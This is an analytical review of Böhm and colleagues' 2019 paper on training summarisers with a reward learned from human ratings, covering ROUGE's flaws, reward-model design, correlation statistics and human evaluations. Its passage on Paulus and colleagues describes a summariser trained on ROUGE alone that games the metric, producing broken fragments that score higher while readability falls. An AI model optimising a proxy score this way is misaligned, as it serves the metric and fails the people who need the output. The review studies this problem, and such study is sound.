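# "Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries" (Böhm et al., 2019): training summarisers on a reward learned from human ratings instead of ROUGE

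## Why look for a reward other than ROUGE?

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a small model to predict how people rate a summary. They then used its predictions as the reward when training summarisers, programs that condense a long document to its main points. People rated the resulting summaries higher than those of systems trained on ROUGE, the word-overlap score that was then the usual reward.

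Extractive summarisers copy whole sentences from an article, while abstractive ones write new sentences, which lets them paraphrase but also introduce mistakes. In the late 2010s researchers tested both kinds mainly on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles. Each article comes with one reference summary, which consists of the story highlights its authors wrote and serves as the model answer. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used 287,113 articles for training and 11,490 for testing. After they truncated long texts, articles averaged 632 tokens (roughly, words) and references 53.

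A single reference summary is an unreliable standard. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, had five people summarise each of 100 articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, but three or more people highlighted the same sentence only 0.63 times per article on average. The team also found stray links, placeholder text and similar noise in about 4% of the CNN/DailyMail test examples. They noted that the best systems at the time only slightly beat lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

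### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is a family of scores that compare a summary with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the size of the reference gives recall (R), and dividing it by the size of the summary gives precision (P). Papers usually report the harmonic mean of the two, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), often multiplied by 100. Only exact matches count, so a synonym doesn't add to the score.

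ROUGE can score a false sentence above a true one, as an error that Böhm and colleagues found in an abstractive summary helps to show. The article said that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, after his opponent Mayweather turned up almost two hours late for a workout. The summary said that Mayweather had made the promise. Suppose the reference had read "Pacquiao has promised to be on time". The false sentence "Mayweather has promised to be on time" shares six of its seven words with that reference, so its precision and recall are both 6/7 and its ROUGE-1 is 0.857. A true paraphrase, "Pacquiao says he will arrive punctually", shares only the name, so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1/7 and its ROUGE-1 is 0.154. The ROUGE-L scores are the same, while ROUGE-2 is 0.833 for the false sentence and zero for the true one. Some researchers, including Böhm and colleagues, remove common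 words like "has" and "to" before counting. Here that would narrow the gap to about 0.67 against 0.29, but the false sentence would still score higher.

The made-up example is deliberately unfair to ROUGE. Over hundreds of articles, such errors partly cancel out, and there is decent evidence that a system's average ROUGE score tracks how people rank systems. Researchers call this system-level correlation. Summary-level correlation instead measures whether ROUGE ranks several summaries of the same article as people do.

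### Why it became the reward, and an early warning

The standard way to train an abstractive summariser is supervised learning. The network receives the article and the first few words of the reference summary, and training raises the probability it assigns to the next word. Paulus and colleagues name two drawbacks. The network continues from the reference's words during training but from its own in use, so errors accumulate. The method also treats one wording as correct when many would be acceptable.

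Reinforcement learning gets around both. The network writes a complete summary, receives a number for it (the reward), and shifts its probabilities towards summaries that earn more. Nothing requires the reward to be a smooth function of the network's parameters, which matters because ROUGE is a count of matches and has no usable gradient. In the version that Paulus and colleagues used, the network produces two summaries of each article, one by sampling words from its own probabilities and one by always taking the likeliest word. The loss is

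(r(likeliest) − r(sampled)) × log p(sampled),

where r is the reward and p the probability that the network gives to the sampled summary. If the sampled summary scores better than the other one, minimising this loss makes it more probable; if it scores worse, less. For r, ROUGE was the obvious candidate. It costs nothing to compute, the references were already there, and papers competed on it anyway.

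Paulus and colleagues trained the same network in three ways, using ROUGE-L as the reward whenever the method required one. Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, and they could see both the article and the reference summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
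| Both mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points but lowered readability by more than two and a half. Relevance also fell, so the harm wasn't limited to style. The typical fault was a string of broken fragments at the end. One summary of a Formula 1 story contains "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and then ends in disconnected words and full stops. It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised network's summary of the same story scored 41.58. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

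The paper's abstract is a little misleading. It reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and, in the next sentence, better human evaluations for "our model", but these results come from different networks. The network trained on ROUGE alone got that score, but people liked it least and preferred the one with mixed training.

The usual remedy became to keep ROUGE as the reward and add the supervised loss to keep the summaries readable. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, did this in all their reinforcement learning experiments, explicitly for readability. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, left the ROUGE-only model's scores out of their comparison because its summaries were hard to read. The problem was well known by 2018, and it predated neural summarisers. Chaganty,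 Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, recall the DUC summarisation contests of the 2000s, where entrants tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but human evaluations hardly improved.

Böhm and colleagues proposed replacing ROUGE as the reward rather than combining it with something else. They argued that a summariser in training never benefits from ROUGE's reliability across hundreds of articles, because each update depends on the score of a single summary. If that score is close to noise, the summariser learns to optimise the wrong thing.

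### The ratings and the test

To measure how bad the summary-level scores were, Böhm et al. needed human ratings of many summaries. Chaganty and colleagues had already collected some to find out how far an automatic metric could cut the cost of human evaluation, which turned out to be 7 to 13%. Their data cover 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles: the reference, two from systems by Abigail See and co-workers, and two from Paulus and colleagues' supervised and mixed networks. The ratings don't include summaries from the network trained on ROUGE alone, the model that most plainly over-optimised the score.

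After a compulsory tutorial, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary on a three-point scale for fluency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. Workers who marked a summary down also had to improve it by editing, which discouraged careless work. Böhm and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and used the average rating for overall quality as the ground truth to predict.

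Published descriptions of the data differ on two points. Böhm and colleagues report five independent raters per summary, while Chaganty and colleagues mention two to three. The smaller figure fits the other reported numbers better, because five raters for 2,500 summaries would give 12,500 judgements, and Chaganty and colleagues report 10,000 for their whole collection, which also includes a question-answering task. The second point is the number of summaries. In their conclusion, Böhm and colleagues write of "2,500 human ratings on 500 summaries", which is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts their own earlier description. Chaganty and colleagues count 2,000 system-written summaries, which matches four systems each summarising 500 articles.

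The number of raters matters because the ratings are noisy. For overall quality, Chaganty and colleagues estimate that disagreement between raters contributes as much variance as real differences between summaries do (0.28 each). Even a perfect metric could then reach a correlation of only about 0.91 with the average of five raters, or about 0.82 with the average of two. These limits are rough and may be lower among summaries of a single article, where the real differences could be smaller.

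Böhm and colleagues compared the human ratings with twelve automatic metrics, all of which need a reference. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. ROUGE-1 reached 0.290, ROUGE-L 0.274 and ROUGE-2 0.259. BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, ranged from 0.256 to 0.317 across its variants. The best of the twelve, which compares sentence embeddings (vectors that encode meaning), reached only 0.329. Noise in the ratings can explain only part of these low correlations. Even with the two-rater ceiling, correcting ROUGE-1 for noise would raise its ordinary linear correlation from 0.30 to roughly 0.37. The learned reward reached about 0.5.

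A reward has a narrower purpose than an evaluation metric because it mainly has to identify the best summaries. The team therefore counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. They then computed each metric's precision, the share of its picks that are good, and recall, the share of good summaries that it picks. ROUGE-1 had a precision of 0.392 and a recall of 0.428. The highest precision of any metric was 0.440 and the highest recall was 0.484, so every metric was wrong in more than half its picks and missed more than half the good summaries.

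The paper gives no chance level for these measures, which makes "below half" hard to interpret, but we can estimate one. Precision divided by recall is nearly the same for all twelve metrics, about 0.91 to 0.92, so they must all select nearly the same number of summaries, as they would if each selected its top two of five. Selecting two of five at random would give a recall of 0.40 and a precision of about 0.37. If that reading is right, ROUGE-1 was barely better than random selection at finding the good summaries.

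The reference is one of the five rated summaries, and it matches itself perfectly on all of these metrics. The paper does not specify whether the team scored it. If they did, the correlations partly reflect how much the raters liked the reference summaries.

### What were the raters judging?

ROUGE predicts these ratings poorly, but whether it is bad at recognising good summaries in general depends on what the ratings measure. Chaganty and colleagues write that they focus on the language quality of summaries and leave content selection to future work. Their appendix describes raters being shown a short summary and doesn't mention the article. Raters who see only the summary can tell whether it is fluent and whether it repeats itself, but not whether it covers the article's main points or whether the points it makes are true.

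ROUGE measures content overlap, so this is close to the least favourable test for it. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) ran roughly the opposite test, contrasting their focus on content with the earlier focus on language. They took 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and the output of 25 systems, broke each reference into about ten short factual statements (such as "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1"), and had four crowd workers per summary mark which statements the summary supported. They found that the ROUGE family did best of eight metrics at the summary level. They give the correlations only as a chart, but Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, recomputed them on the same data. In these figures, ROUGE-1 is the only member of the family that beats BERTScore, a newer metric that compares word embeddings.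 ROUGE-1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the human scores, and BERTScore has 0.46. ROUGE-2 has 0.43, ROUGE-L 0.42, and MoverScore, another embedding-based metric, 0.36.

*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) gives a finer breakdown by correlating ROUGE-1 with human ratings from SummEval, a collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries that people rated separately for different qualities. Combined with the other results, this gives a rough ranking.

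| What people judged | Spearman correlation with ROUGE-1 | Who computed it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the reference that the summary contains | 0.50 | Zhang and Bansal |
| Informativeness | 0.33 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Overall quality, in the language-focused ratings | 0.29 | Böhm and colleagues |
| Coherence | 0.17 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Factual correctness | 0.16 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Fluency | 0.12 | Yuan and colleagues |

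The rows come from different summaries and raters, and the top one uses the recall version of ROUGE, so small differences mean little. The broad pattern is what one would expect if ROUGE tracks content better than language, and it largely explains how both papers can be right. ROUGE can be moderately good at detecting whether a summary contains what the reference contains, but bad at detecting whether someone who hasn't read the article will find the summary well written.

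But the top row overstates how well ROUGE measures informativeness, because Bhandari and colleagues took their list of facts from the same single reference that ROUGE compares against. A summary that covers other, equally important parts of the article scores low on both measures, which raises the correlation. When people judge informativeness directly, the correlation drops to 0.33, barely above the 0.29 that Böhm and colleagues objected to.

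*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the missing articles don't explain the rest of the gap. In that study, people scored summaries from twelve CNN/DailyMail systems on 100 articles under several sets of instructions. In one, raters saw only the summary and had to imagine the article behind it. In another they had the article, and in a third they judged how similar the summary was to the reference. At the system level, ROUGE-1's rank correlation (Kendall's tau this time) was −0.06 with the first set of scores, −0.21 with the second and 0.84 with the third, so giving raters the article did not improve ROUGE's agreement with them. The first two sets of scores agreed closely at the system level, with a linear correlation of 0.93, but less closely for individual summaries, where it was 0.53.

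The results seem to depend on whether people judge summaries freely or check them against the reference. When people judged freely, they favoured longer summaries. In a side comparison, they also rated the references below every system. With the article in view, they gave the references 2.94 out of 5 and the language model GPT-3 3.76. However, a correlation across only twelve systems is imprecise, and raters agreed with each other only weakly in both free-judgement conditions.

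Liu and colleagues conclude that free ratings mix the quality of the summary with tastes that have little to do with the article, and that a metric like ROUGE should be tested against human comparisons of the summary with the reference. That is reasonable advice for testing a metric but less helpful for choosing a reward, because agreement with the reference is only a proxy for how well a summary serves its reader, and readers do not seem especially fond of the references. There is therefore still a case for looking beyond ROUGE. The results of Paulus and colleagues support it independently, since their raters did have the article and still gave the ROUGE-trained summaries lower scores.

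The case for replacing ROUGE with these particular ratings is weaker. The new reward takes both the article and the summary as input, but it was trained on ratings from people who, judging by the appendix, saw only the summary. Without the article, a rater can't tell whether a summary names the right boxer as the one who promised to be on time.

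## How was the reward learned, and how well does it predict human ratings?

The learned reward is a function R(x, y) that takes an article x and a summary y and returns one number. Böhm and colleagues fitted it to the 2,500 rated summaries so that its scores would be as close as possible to people's ratings. They tried several ways of turning text into numbers and two ways of measuring closeness. The version they later used to train summarisers puts a small network on top of BERT, a Google language model that converts text into vectors.

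### From two texts to one score

BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and many news articles are longer. The paper and its supplement give the following procedure:

1. Cut the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, each starting 128 tokens after the last. An article of 800 tokens needs four windows, while a typical summary fits into one.
2. Run BERT on each window and keep a single vector of 1,024 numbers, the one for a special token at the start that stands for the whole window.
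3. Average the vectors of all the windows. The article and the summary go through these steps separately, so each ends up with one vector.
4. Join the two vectors end to end, which gives 2,048 numbers.
5. Feed these into a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero (a ReLU). A weighted sum of the units is the score.

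The team trained only the network in the last step and left BERT frozen, because they had few ratings and adjusting BERT through sliding windows would have taken a lot of computing power. The small network still has about 2.1 million weights, and each training run fitted them to only about 1,600 summaries. To discourage memorisation, the team used dropout, switching off a random half of the inputs and hidden units at each training step.

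This design takes little compute but loses a lot of detail. BERT never processes the article and the summary together, so the model can't compare individual words between them. If a summary names Mayweather where the article has Pacquiao, the error only slightly shifts one of the two vectors. The averaging also gives the opening of a long article less weight than its middle, although news stories tend to put their main points first. In the 800-token example, the first 128 tokens fall into only one of the four windows.

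Böhm and colleagues compared BERT with two encoders built on GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every context. CNN-RNN runs a convolutional network over the words of each sentence and then a recurrent network over the sentences. PMeans-RNN replaces the convolutional network with several kinds of average of the word vectors, including their minimum and maximum.

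They also tried a second design, SimRed, which does compare the two texts directly. It measures the similarity of two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and computes

R = α × (average similarity between summary sentences and article sentences) − (1 − α) × (average squared similarity between pairs of summary sentences),

with α set to 0.85. The first term is meant to capture how informative the summary is, and the second penalises repetition.

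### Two ways to fit the ratings

The simpler loss treats the task as regression. It is the average of (R\* − R)², where R\* is the human rating and R is the model's prediction, so the model is trained to reproduce the ratings themselves.

The other loss uses only the order of the ratings. If two summaries of the same article have scores r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that people prefer the first is

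P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

and the loss is −log P for whichever summary people rated higher. Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The probability is then 0.69. If people did prefer the first summary, the loss is 0.37. If they preferred the second, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. This form later became standard, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common kind of reward model under the name Bradley-Terry.

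Five summaries per article give at most ten pairs, or 5,000 for the whole dataset. The real number is lower because tied pairs are dropped, and averages of a few ratings on a three-point scale must tie fairly often. The preference loss also ignores the size of the difference between two ratings, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. But it doesn't require ratings. Böhm and colleagues point out that people could choose between summaries instead, and that such choices are cheaper to collect than ratings.

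Only differences between scores affect this loss, so their absolute level has no meaning. In the supplement's plots, the BERT model trained this way gives scores between roughly 3.5 and 5 to summaries that people rated from −1 to 1. A gap of 1.5, about the full width of the score range, corresponds to a preference probability of 0.82, so the predicted preferences are rarely close to certain.

### How well the scores match

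Böhm and colleagues tested every combination by five-fold cross-validation. They trained on 64% of the data, validated on 16% and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. Precision and recall refer to the "good" summaries defined earlier.

| Design | Encoder | Spearman, regression loss | Spearman, preference loss | Precision, preference loss | Recall, preference loss |
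|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors | CNN-RNN | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.481 | 0.524 |
| Joined vectors | PMeans-RNN | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.502 | 0.556 |
| Joined vectors | BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.556 | 0.608 |
| SimRed | CNN | 0.340 | 0.396 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| SimRed | PMeans | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.507 | 0.551 |
| SimRed | BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 | 0.485 | 0.533 |

With joined vectors, the encoder mattered far more than the loss. Replacing CNN-RNN with BERT raised the Spearman correlation by 0.19 under the preference loss. Switching the BERT model to the preference loss raised it by less than 0.02, and raised the Pearson correlation only from 0.526 to 0.531. The paper credits the preference loss with more precise ranking, and that loss did give the higher Spearman correlation in all six rows of the table. But for the BERT model, the supplement reports p-values of 0.468 (Spearman) and 0.106 (Pearson)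 for the difference between losses, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

BERT was the best encoder for joined vectors but the worst for SimRed. One likely reason is that BERT's raw vectors capture similarity poorly. On their code page, Böhm and colleagues list a Spearman correlation of only 0.132 between the human ratings and the cosine similarity of summary and article when plain BERT encodes both. With a variant of BERT trained to compare sentences, the correlation is 0.258 or 0.272, depending on the variant's training data.

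The learned reward's correlation with human ratings is 0.505, clearly better than ROUGE-1's 0.290. The improvement is even clearer in identifying good summaries. The learned reward found 61% of them, while ROUGE-1 found 43% and random selection would find about 40%. But 44% of the summaries the learned reward picks as good don't meet the team's own definition of good.

The paper describes the learned reward's advantage over the reference-based metrics as statistically significant. That holds for Spearman correlation, precision and recall, but the supplement marks the Pearson comparison as not significant for four of the twelve metrics, including ROUGE-1 (p = 0.201). The ROUGE-1 result is odd because the gap in Pearson correlation (0.531 against 0.304) is slightly wider than the gap in Spearman correlation, which has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Neither document explains the mismatch. With 2,500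 summaries, a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, so there may be an error in the test or the table.

The code page also differs from the paper on the learned metric's correlations, listing 0.583 (Spearman) and 0.609 (Pearson), both about 0.08 higher. The figures for the older metrics hardly differ. Those for METEOR, another word-overlap score, are identical, and those for ROUGE-2 are within 0.001. Böhm and colleagues don't state on the code page whether the learned metric's figures come from held-out summaries. Scoring the model partly on its own training data would raise the learned metric's figures and leave the others unchanged, but a retrained model could also explain the difference. The paper's cross-validated figures of 0.505 and 0.531 are safer.

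### How much of the shortfall is noise?

The limit that disagreement between raters sets even for a perfect predictor follows from the equal variances that Chaganty and colleagues estimated for raters and for summaries. Averaging k raters divides the raters' variance by k, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of

√(0.28 / (0.28 + 0.28/k)) = √(k / (k + 1))

with the average rating, or 0.91 for five raters and 0.82 for two. Dividing the reward's Pearson correlation of 0.531 by these limits gives an estimate of how well it would match noise-free ratings, about 0.58 with five raters and 0.65 with two. Noise therefore hides some of the reward's accuracy, but most of the shortfall comes from the model.

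These numbers are rough, partly because the formula treats raters' errors as independent, which Chaganty and colleagues admit isn't quite true of their data.

Böhm and colleagues trained on ratings of overall quality, although Chaganty and colleagues had also measured a less noisy target, how much raters had to edit each summary to fix it. Relative to the real differences between summaries, raters disagreed about a third as much on edits as on overall quality (0.36 against 1.00). With two raters per summary, using edits would raise the limit from 0.82 to about 0.92.

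### Does the reward use the article?

The model receives the article, but that doesn't guarantee that the article affects its preferences. The code page raises a specific doubt. Where the paper has a network with a hidden layer, Böhm and colleagues describe the second training step there as fitting "a linear model on top of the vectors", and their sample command sets the model type to "linear". Suppose the model is purely linear, with weights a for the article's vector x, weights b for the summary's vector y, and a constant c. For two summaries of the same article,

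R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = (a·x + b·y₁ + c) − (a·x + b·y₂ + c) = b·(y₁ − y₂).

In such a model, the article's contribution cancels out when the scores of two summaries are compared, so the model would rank the same five summaries in the same order for any article. Training wouldn't correct this, because the preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which the article doesn't affect. A summariser trained on this reward could not score higher by being faithful to its source.

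The argument holds only if "linear" is meant literally. The word could be loose shorthand for a network with a linear output layer, which would describe the paper's model too. The argument doesn't apply to that model, because each hidden unit outputs zero until its weighted sum turns positive. The article can push that sum above or below zero and so change how the unit responds to the summary. The article could therefore matter, but the hidden layer alone doesn't show that it does. Scoring summaries against the wrong articles and measuring how far the correlation falls would be a simple test, but Böhm and colleagues report no such experiment.

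Indirect evidence suggests that a model could predict human ratings about as well without the article. *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (Zhu and Bhat, 2020) introduced a metric that takes only the summary as input. It adds up four scores, for grammar, repetition, how closely neighbouring sentences are related, and whether the sentences come in a natural order. On the overall ratings from Chaganty and colleagues, it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.52 and a Pearson correlation of 0.54, marginally above the learned reward's 0.505 and 0.531. Zhu and Bhat also tested the model from *SumQE* (2019), which fine-tunes BERT to predict ratings of linguistic quality and doesn't use the article either. The version they tested was trained on summaries from the DUC contests and still reached 0.46 and 0.48.

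The comparison is only approximate, because Zhu and Bhat used 2,086 system-written summaries and left out the references. The best ROUGE variant reached only 0.17 in their test. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning*, found 0.195 for ROUGE-1 on a similar set of 1,996 summaries. Both figures are well below the 0.290 that Böhm and colleagues report. This gap would be expected if Böhm and colleagues included the references in their test, because each reference matches itself perfectly. If so, ROUGE is even worse at predicting these ratings than their paper suggests.

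The raters apparently didn't see the article, so it isn't surprising that a metric that doesn't use it does so well. Wu and colleagues sorted the rating categories of several datasets into semantic and linguistic ones, and put all three of Chaganty and colleagues' categories under linguistic quality. The learned reward may well have picked up some information from the articles, but that information would have helped little in predicting the ratings.

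### A test on content

*SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) later tested how well the learned reward predicts human judgements of content. Its aim was to find ways to score summaries of several articles without references. Yang Gao also co-wrote the original paper. The data came from two summarisation contests held in 2008 and 2009, with 48 and 44 topics respectively. Each topic has ten news articles, four reference summaries and more than 50 machine-written summaries of up to 100 words. The human scores are Pyramid scores, which measure how much of the important content a summary covers.

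| Metric | Needs references? | Pearson, 2008 | Pearson, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | No | 0.022 | 0.075 |
| Cosine similarity of BERT vectors | No | 0.035 | 0.130 |
| Difference between word distributions | No | 0.381 | 0.388 |
| SUPERT, best version | No | 0.492 | 0.454 |
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.747 | 0.808 |

The learned reward's scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings. ROUGE-1 had the advantage of four references per topic, but that can't fully explain why the learned reward did worse, because comparing word frequencies in the summary and the articles, which needs neither references nor ratings, reached a correlation of 0.38. SUPERT did better still by using the first 10 or 15 sentences of each article as a makeshift reference.

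Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward's design for single documents. That is plausible, and BERT's vectors probably contributed too, since plain cosine similarity between them did almost as badly. But the change of target could explain the result equally well, because a reward fitted to ratings of language quality won't necessarily predict how many important facts a summary contains. The test changed the number of articles, the systems and the quality being judged together, so it can't separate these explanations. Chaganty and colleagues had already warned more generally that, in their experience, learned metrics had trouble generalising to different systems.

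In the original paper, Böhm and colleagues offered a partial defence, arguing that a good reward isn't necessarily a good evaluation metric. A metric should rank summaries at every level of quality and work across genres and types of summary, whereas a reward can serve a single task. By that standard, failing on multi-document summaries from 2008 matters little for a reward meant for CNN/DailyMail. The defence is weaker if the reward failed because it was insensitive to content, since a summariser for single articles also has to choose the right content.

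A metric usually scores finished systems, but a reward also has to score whatever a summariser produces during training, including text far worse than anything in the ratings. The supplement shows that the learned rewards' scores for the summaries humans rated lowest were spread almost evenly instead of clustering at the bottom. Böhm and colleagues explain that the rated summaries came from strong systems, so the models were trained on few bad examples and hardly learned to give them low scores. A summariser that starts producing a bad kind of summary could therefore still receive a high reward for it.

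## Did people prefer the summaries trained on the learned reward?

In both of Böhm and colleagues' tests, people rated summaries from the system trained on the learned reward higher. One test compared two versions of the abstractive system ExtAbsRL, one trained on ROUGE and the other on the learned reward. The other compared NeuralTD, an extractive system trained on the learned reward, with two extractive systems trained on ROUGE. The abstractive test is better evidence for the learned reward, because the extractive systems differed in much more than their rewards.

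### How the two summarisers use the reward

NeuralTD builds a summary by adding one sentence from the article at a time. A neural network estimates the value V of each draft, meaning how good a summary it is likely to lead to. From a draft d, the program adds sentence s with probability

π(s) = exp V(d + s) / Σ exp V(d + s′),

where the sum runs over all the sentences not yet in the draft. If three sentences remain and would lead to drafts with values of 2, 1 and 1, their probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

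*Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019) describes how the network learns these values. Each training step takes a complete summary, splits it into successive drafts and moves the value of each draft towards the value of the next. The last draft's value moves towards the reward for the whole summary. Over many steps, this reward comes to influence the values of even the earliest drafts. Böhm and colleagues give the learned reward only once the summary is complete, because they assume the model can't score unfinished ones precisely.

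NeuralTD also learns from scratch on every test article, instead of learning one policy from a large training set and applying it to new articles. This is possible only because the learned reward needs no reference summary, and it makes each summary take longer to produce. Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, timed a similar but simpler system on an ordinary four-core processor. It took 34 seconds for each group of related news articles, while a system with one policy for all inputs took 4 seconds. Those groups contained hundreds of sentences, so a single article should take less time.

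Chen and Bansal's ExtAbsRL has an extractor, which picks sentences from the article, and a rewriter, which shortens and paraphrases each one. Reinforcement learning changes only the extractor, so that optimising for a high score can't make the rewriter less fluent. In the original version, the reward for each rewritten sentence is its ROUGE-L score against the corresponding reference sentence, or zero if the sentence is surplus. The reward for the finished summary is its ROUGE-1 score.

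Böhm and colleagues replaced all of this with the learned reward R. Each new sentence earns the change it makes to the score,

rₜ = R(x, yₜ) − R(x, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the article and yₜ is the summary after t sentences. The finished summary y then earns R(x, y) as well. When the steps are added up, everything cancels except the first and last scores, so the undiscounted total is 2R(x, y) − R(x, empty summary). The stepwise rewards therefore don't change which summary is best for an article, but they do tell the extractor sooner which sentences helped. They also rely on scores for unfinished summaries, which the team had considered too imprecise to use in NeuralTD.

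The rewriter is fixed, so the learned reward can affect only which sentences it receives. The reward can't be used to train the rewriter to avoid mistakes like the one about Pacquiao's promise.

### Changing the reward in one system

For the abstractive test, three people rated summaries of 20 CNN/DailyMail articles, two per article, on a scale from 1 to 3. Böhm and colleagues asked them to consider whether each summary was informative, concise, grammatical and faithful to the article.

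| Reward for ExtAbsRL | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Rated higher on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned reward | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

The paper gives a p-value of 0.0057 for the difference in average ratings. A sign test, which ignores the size of the differences and counts only wins and losses, gives a similar answer. The percentages correspond to 15 wins for the learned reward, 3 losses and 2 ties. If both versions were equally good, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 in either direction would be

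2 × (816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0075.

Even if both ties counted as losses, the p-value would be about 0.04, so the choice of articles alone is unlikely to have produced the result. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the learned reward's share of wins among untied articles runs from about 59% to 96%.

The result is also more encouraging than the training data would suggest. The people whose ratings trained the reward apparently never saw the articles, whereas these raters had broader instructions to consider informativeness and faithfulness. Whatever the reward had learned, it led the extractor to sentences that these raters preferred.

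But the p-values don't account for differences between training runs. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when repeated with another random seed, and Böhm and colleagues report no repeated runs, so they may have compared a lucky run with an unlucky one. They also don't report how well the raters agreed or whether the raters knew which system wrote each summary.

The two versions may also have differed in more than their rewards. The ROUGE scores listed for the original system match those that Chen and Bansal reported for a version with an extra step that chooses among alternative rewrites to minimise repeated phrases. Böhm and colleagues don't say whether their version included this step. If it didn't, the learned reward was at a disadvantage, which would make its win slightly more impressive.

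The team attributes part of the improvement to less repetition. Six of the 20 summaries trained on the ROUGE reward contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the 20 trained on the learned reward. This is weak evidence, because even in the most favourable case, where four articles improved and none got worse, a sign test would give p = 0.125.

A much larger sample suggests the opposite. *SummEval* (2020) collected the output of 23 summarisation models on the CNN/DailyMail test set, including summaries supplied for Böhm and colleagues' paper. In those summaries, 9.0% of word pairs were repeats, the highest share of any system listed, compared with 3.7% for the original ExtAbsRL. *SummEval* labels these summaries "NeuralTD" but lists them as abstractive. Their copied passages average 12 words, close to ExtAbsRL's 10, while those of the extractive systems average at least 27. They therefore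 probably came from the abstractive system trained on the learned reward. If so, the drop from six to two doesn't reflect how the system generally behaves, although the repetition could come from a missing repetition filter rather than the reward.

The ROUGE-trained version wasn't a very strong baseline either. When three experts rated summaries of 100 articles for *SummEval*, they gave the original ExtAbsRL 2.38 out of 5 for coherence. Only one system scored lower, and the reference summaries got 3.26. The test doesn't show whether the learned reward would have helped a better system as much.

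### The extractive test and its missing baseline

In the extractive test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles for informativeness and conciseness on a scale of 1 to 3. The test compared NeuralTD with Refresh, a sentence-ranking system from *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and with ExtAbsRL without its rewriter.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average length in tokens | Average rating | Rated best on |
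|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned, plus a bonus for opening sentences | 39.6 | 85.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% of articles |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 83.4 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL, extractive version | ROUGE | 41.5 | 94.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The percentages add up to 110 because systems could tie for first place. NeuralTD's lead over Refresh was significant (p = 0.0088), although its ROUGE scores were lower than those of most recent systems. The raters ranked the systems in the reverse of their ROUGE-1 order. With only three systems, that could easily be a coincidence, but it shows that ROUGE can be badly misleading when the scores are close.

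Böhm and colleagues note that four of ExtAbsRL's 30 summaries contained redundant sentences and received an average rating of only 1.2. But repetition can't explain most of the gap. If 1.66 is the average over all 30 summaries, leaving out those four would raise it only to about 1.73, still far below Refresh's average.

It is hard to say how much of NeuralTD's success came from the learned reward, because its competitors used other algorithms and learned one policy for all articles. NeuralTD also received an extra reward of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. The team chose this value by trying several between 0.1 and 0.9 and inspecting the resulting summaries by hand, so human judgement influenced the system beyond the 2,500 rated summaries.

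Böhm et al. call the bonus small, but selecting all three opening sentences adds 1.5, which is about the full range of the learned reward's scores on the rated summaries. Unless they rescaled the reward first, which they don't mention, the bonus could outweigh almost any difference in learned reward between summaries.

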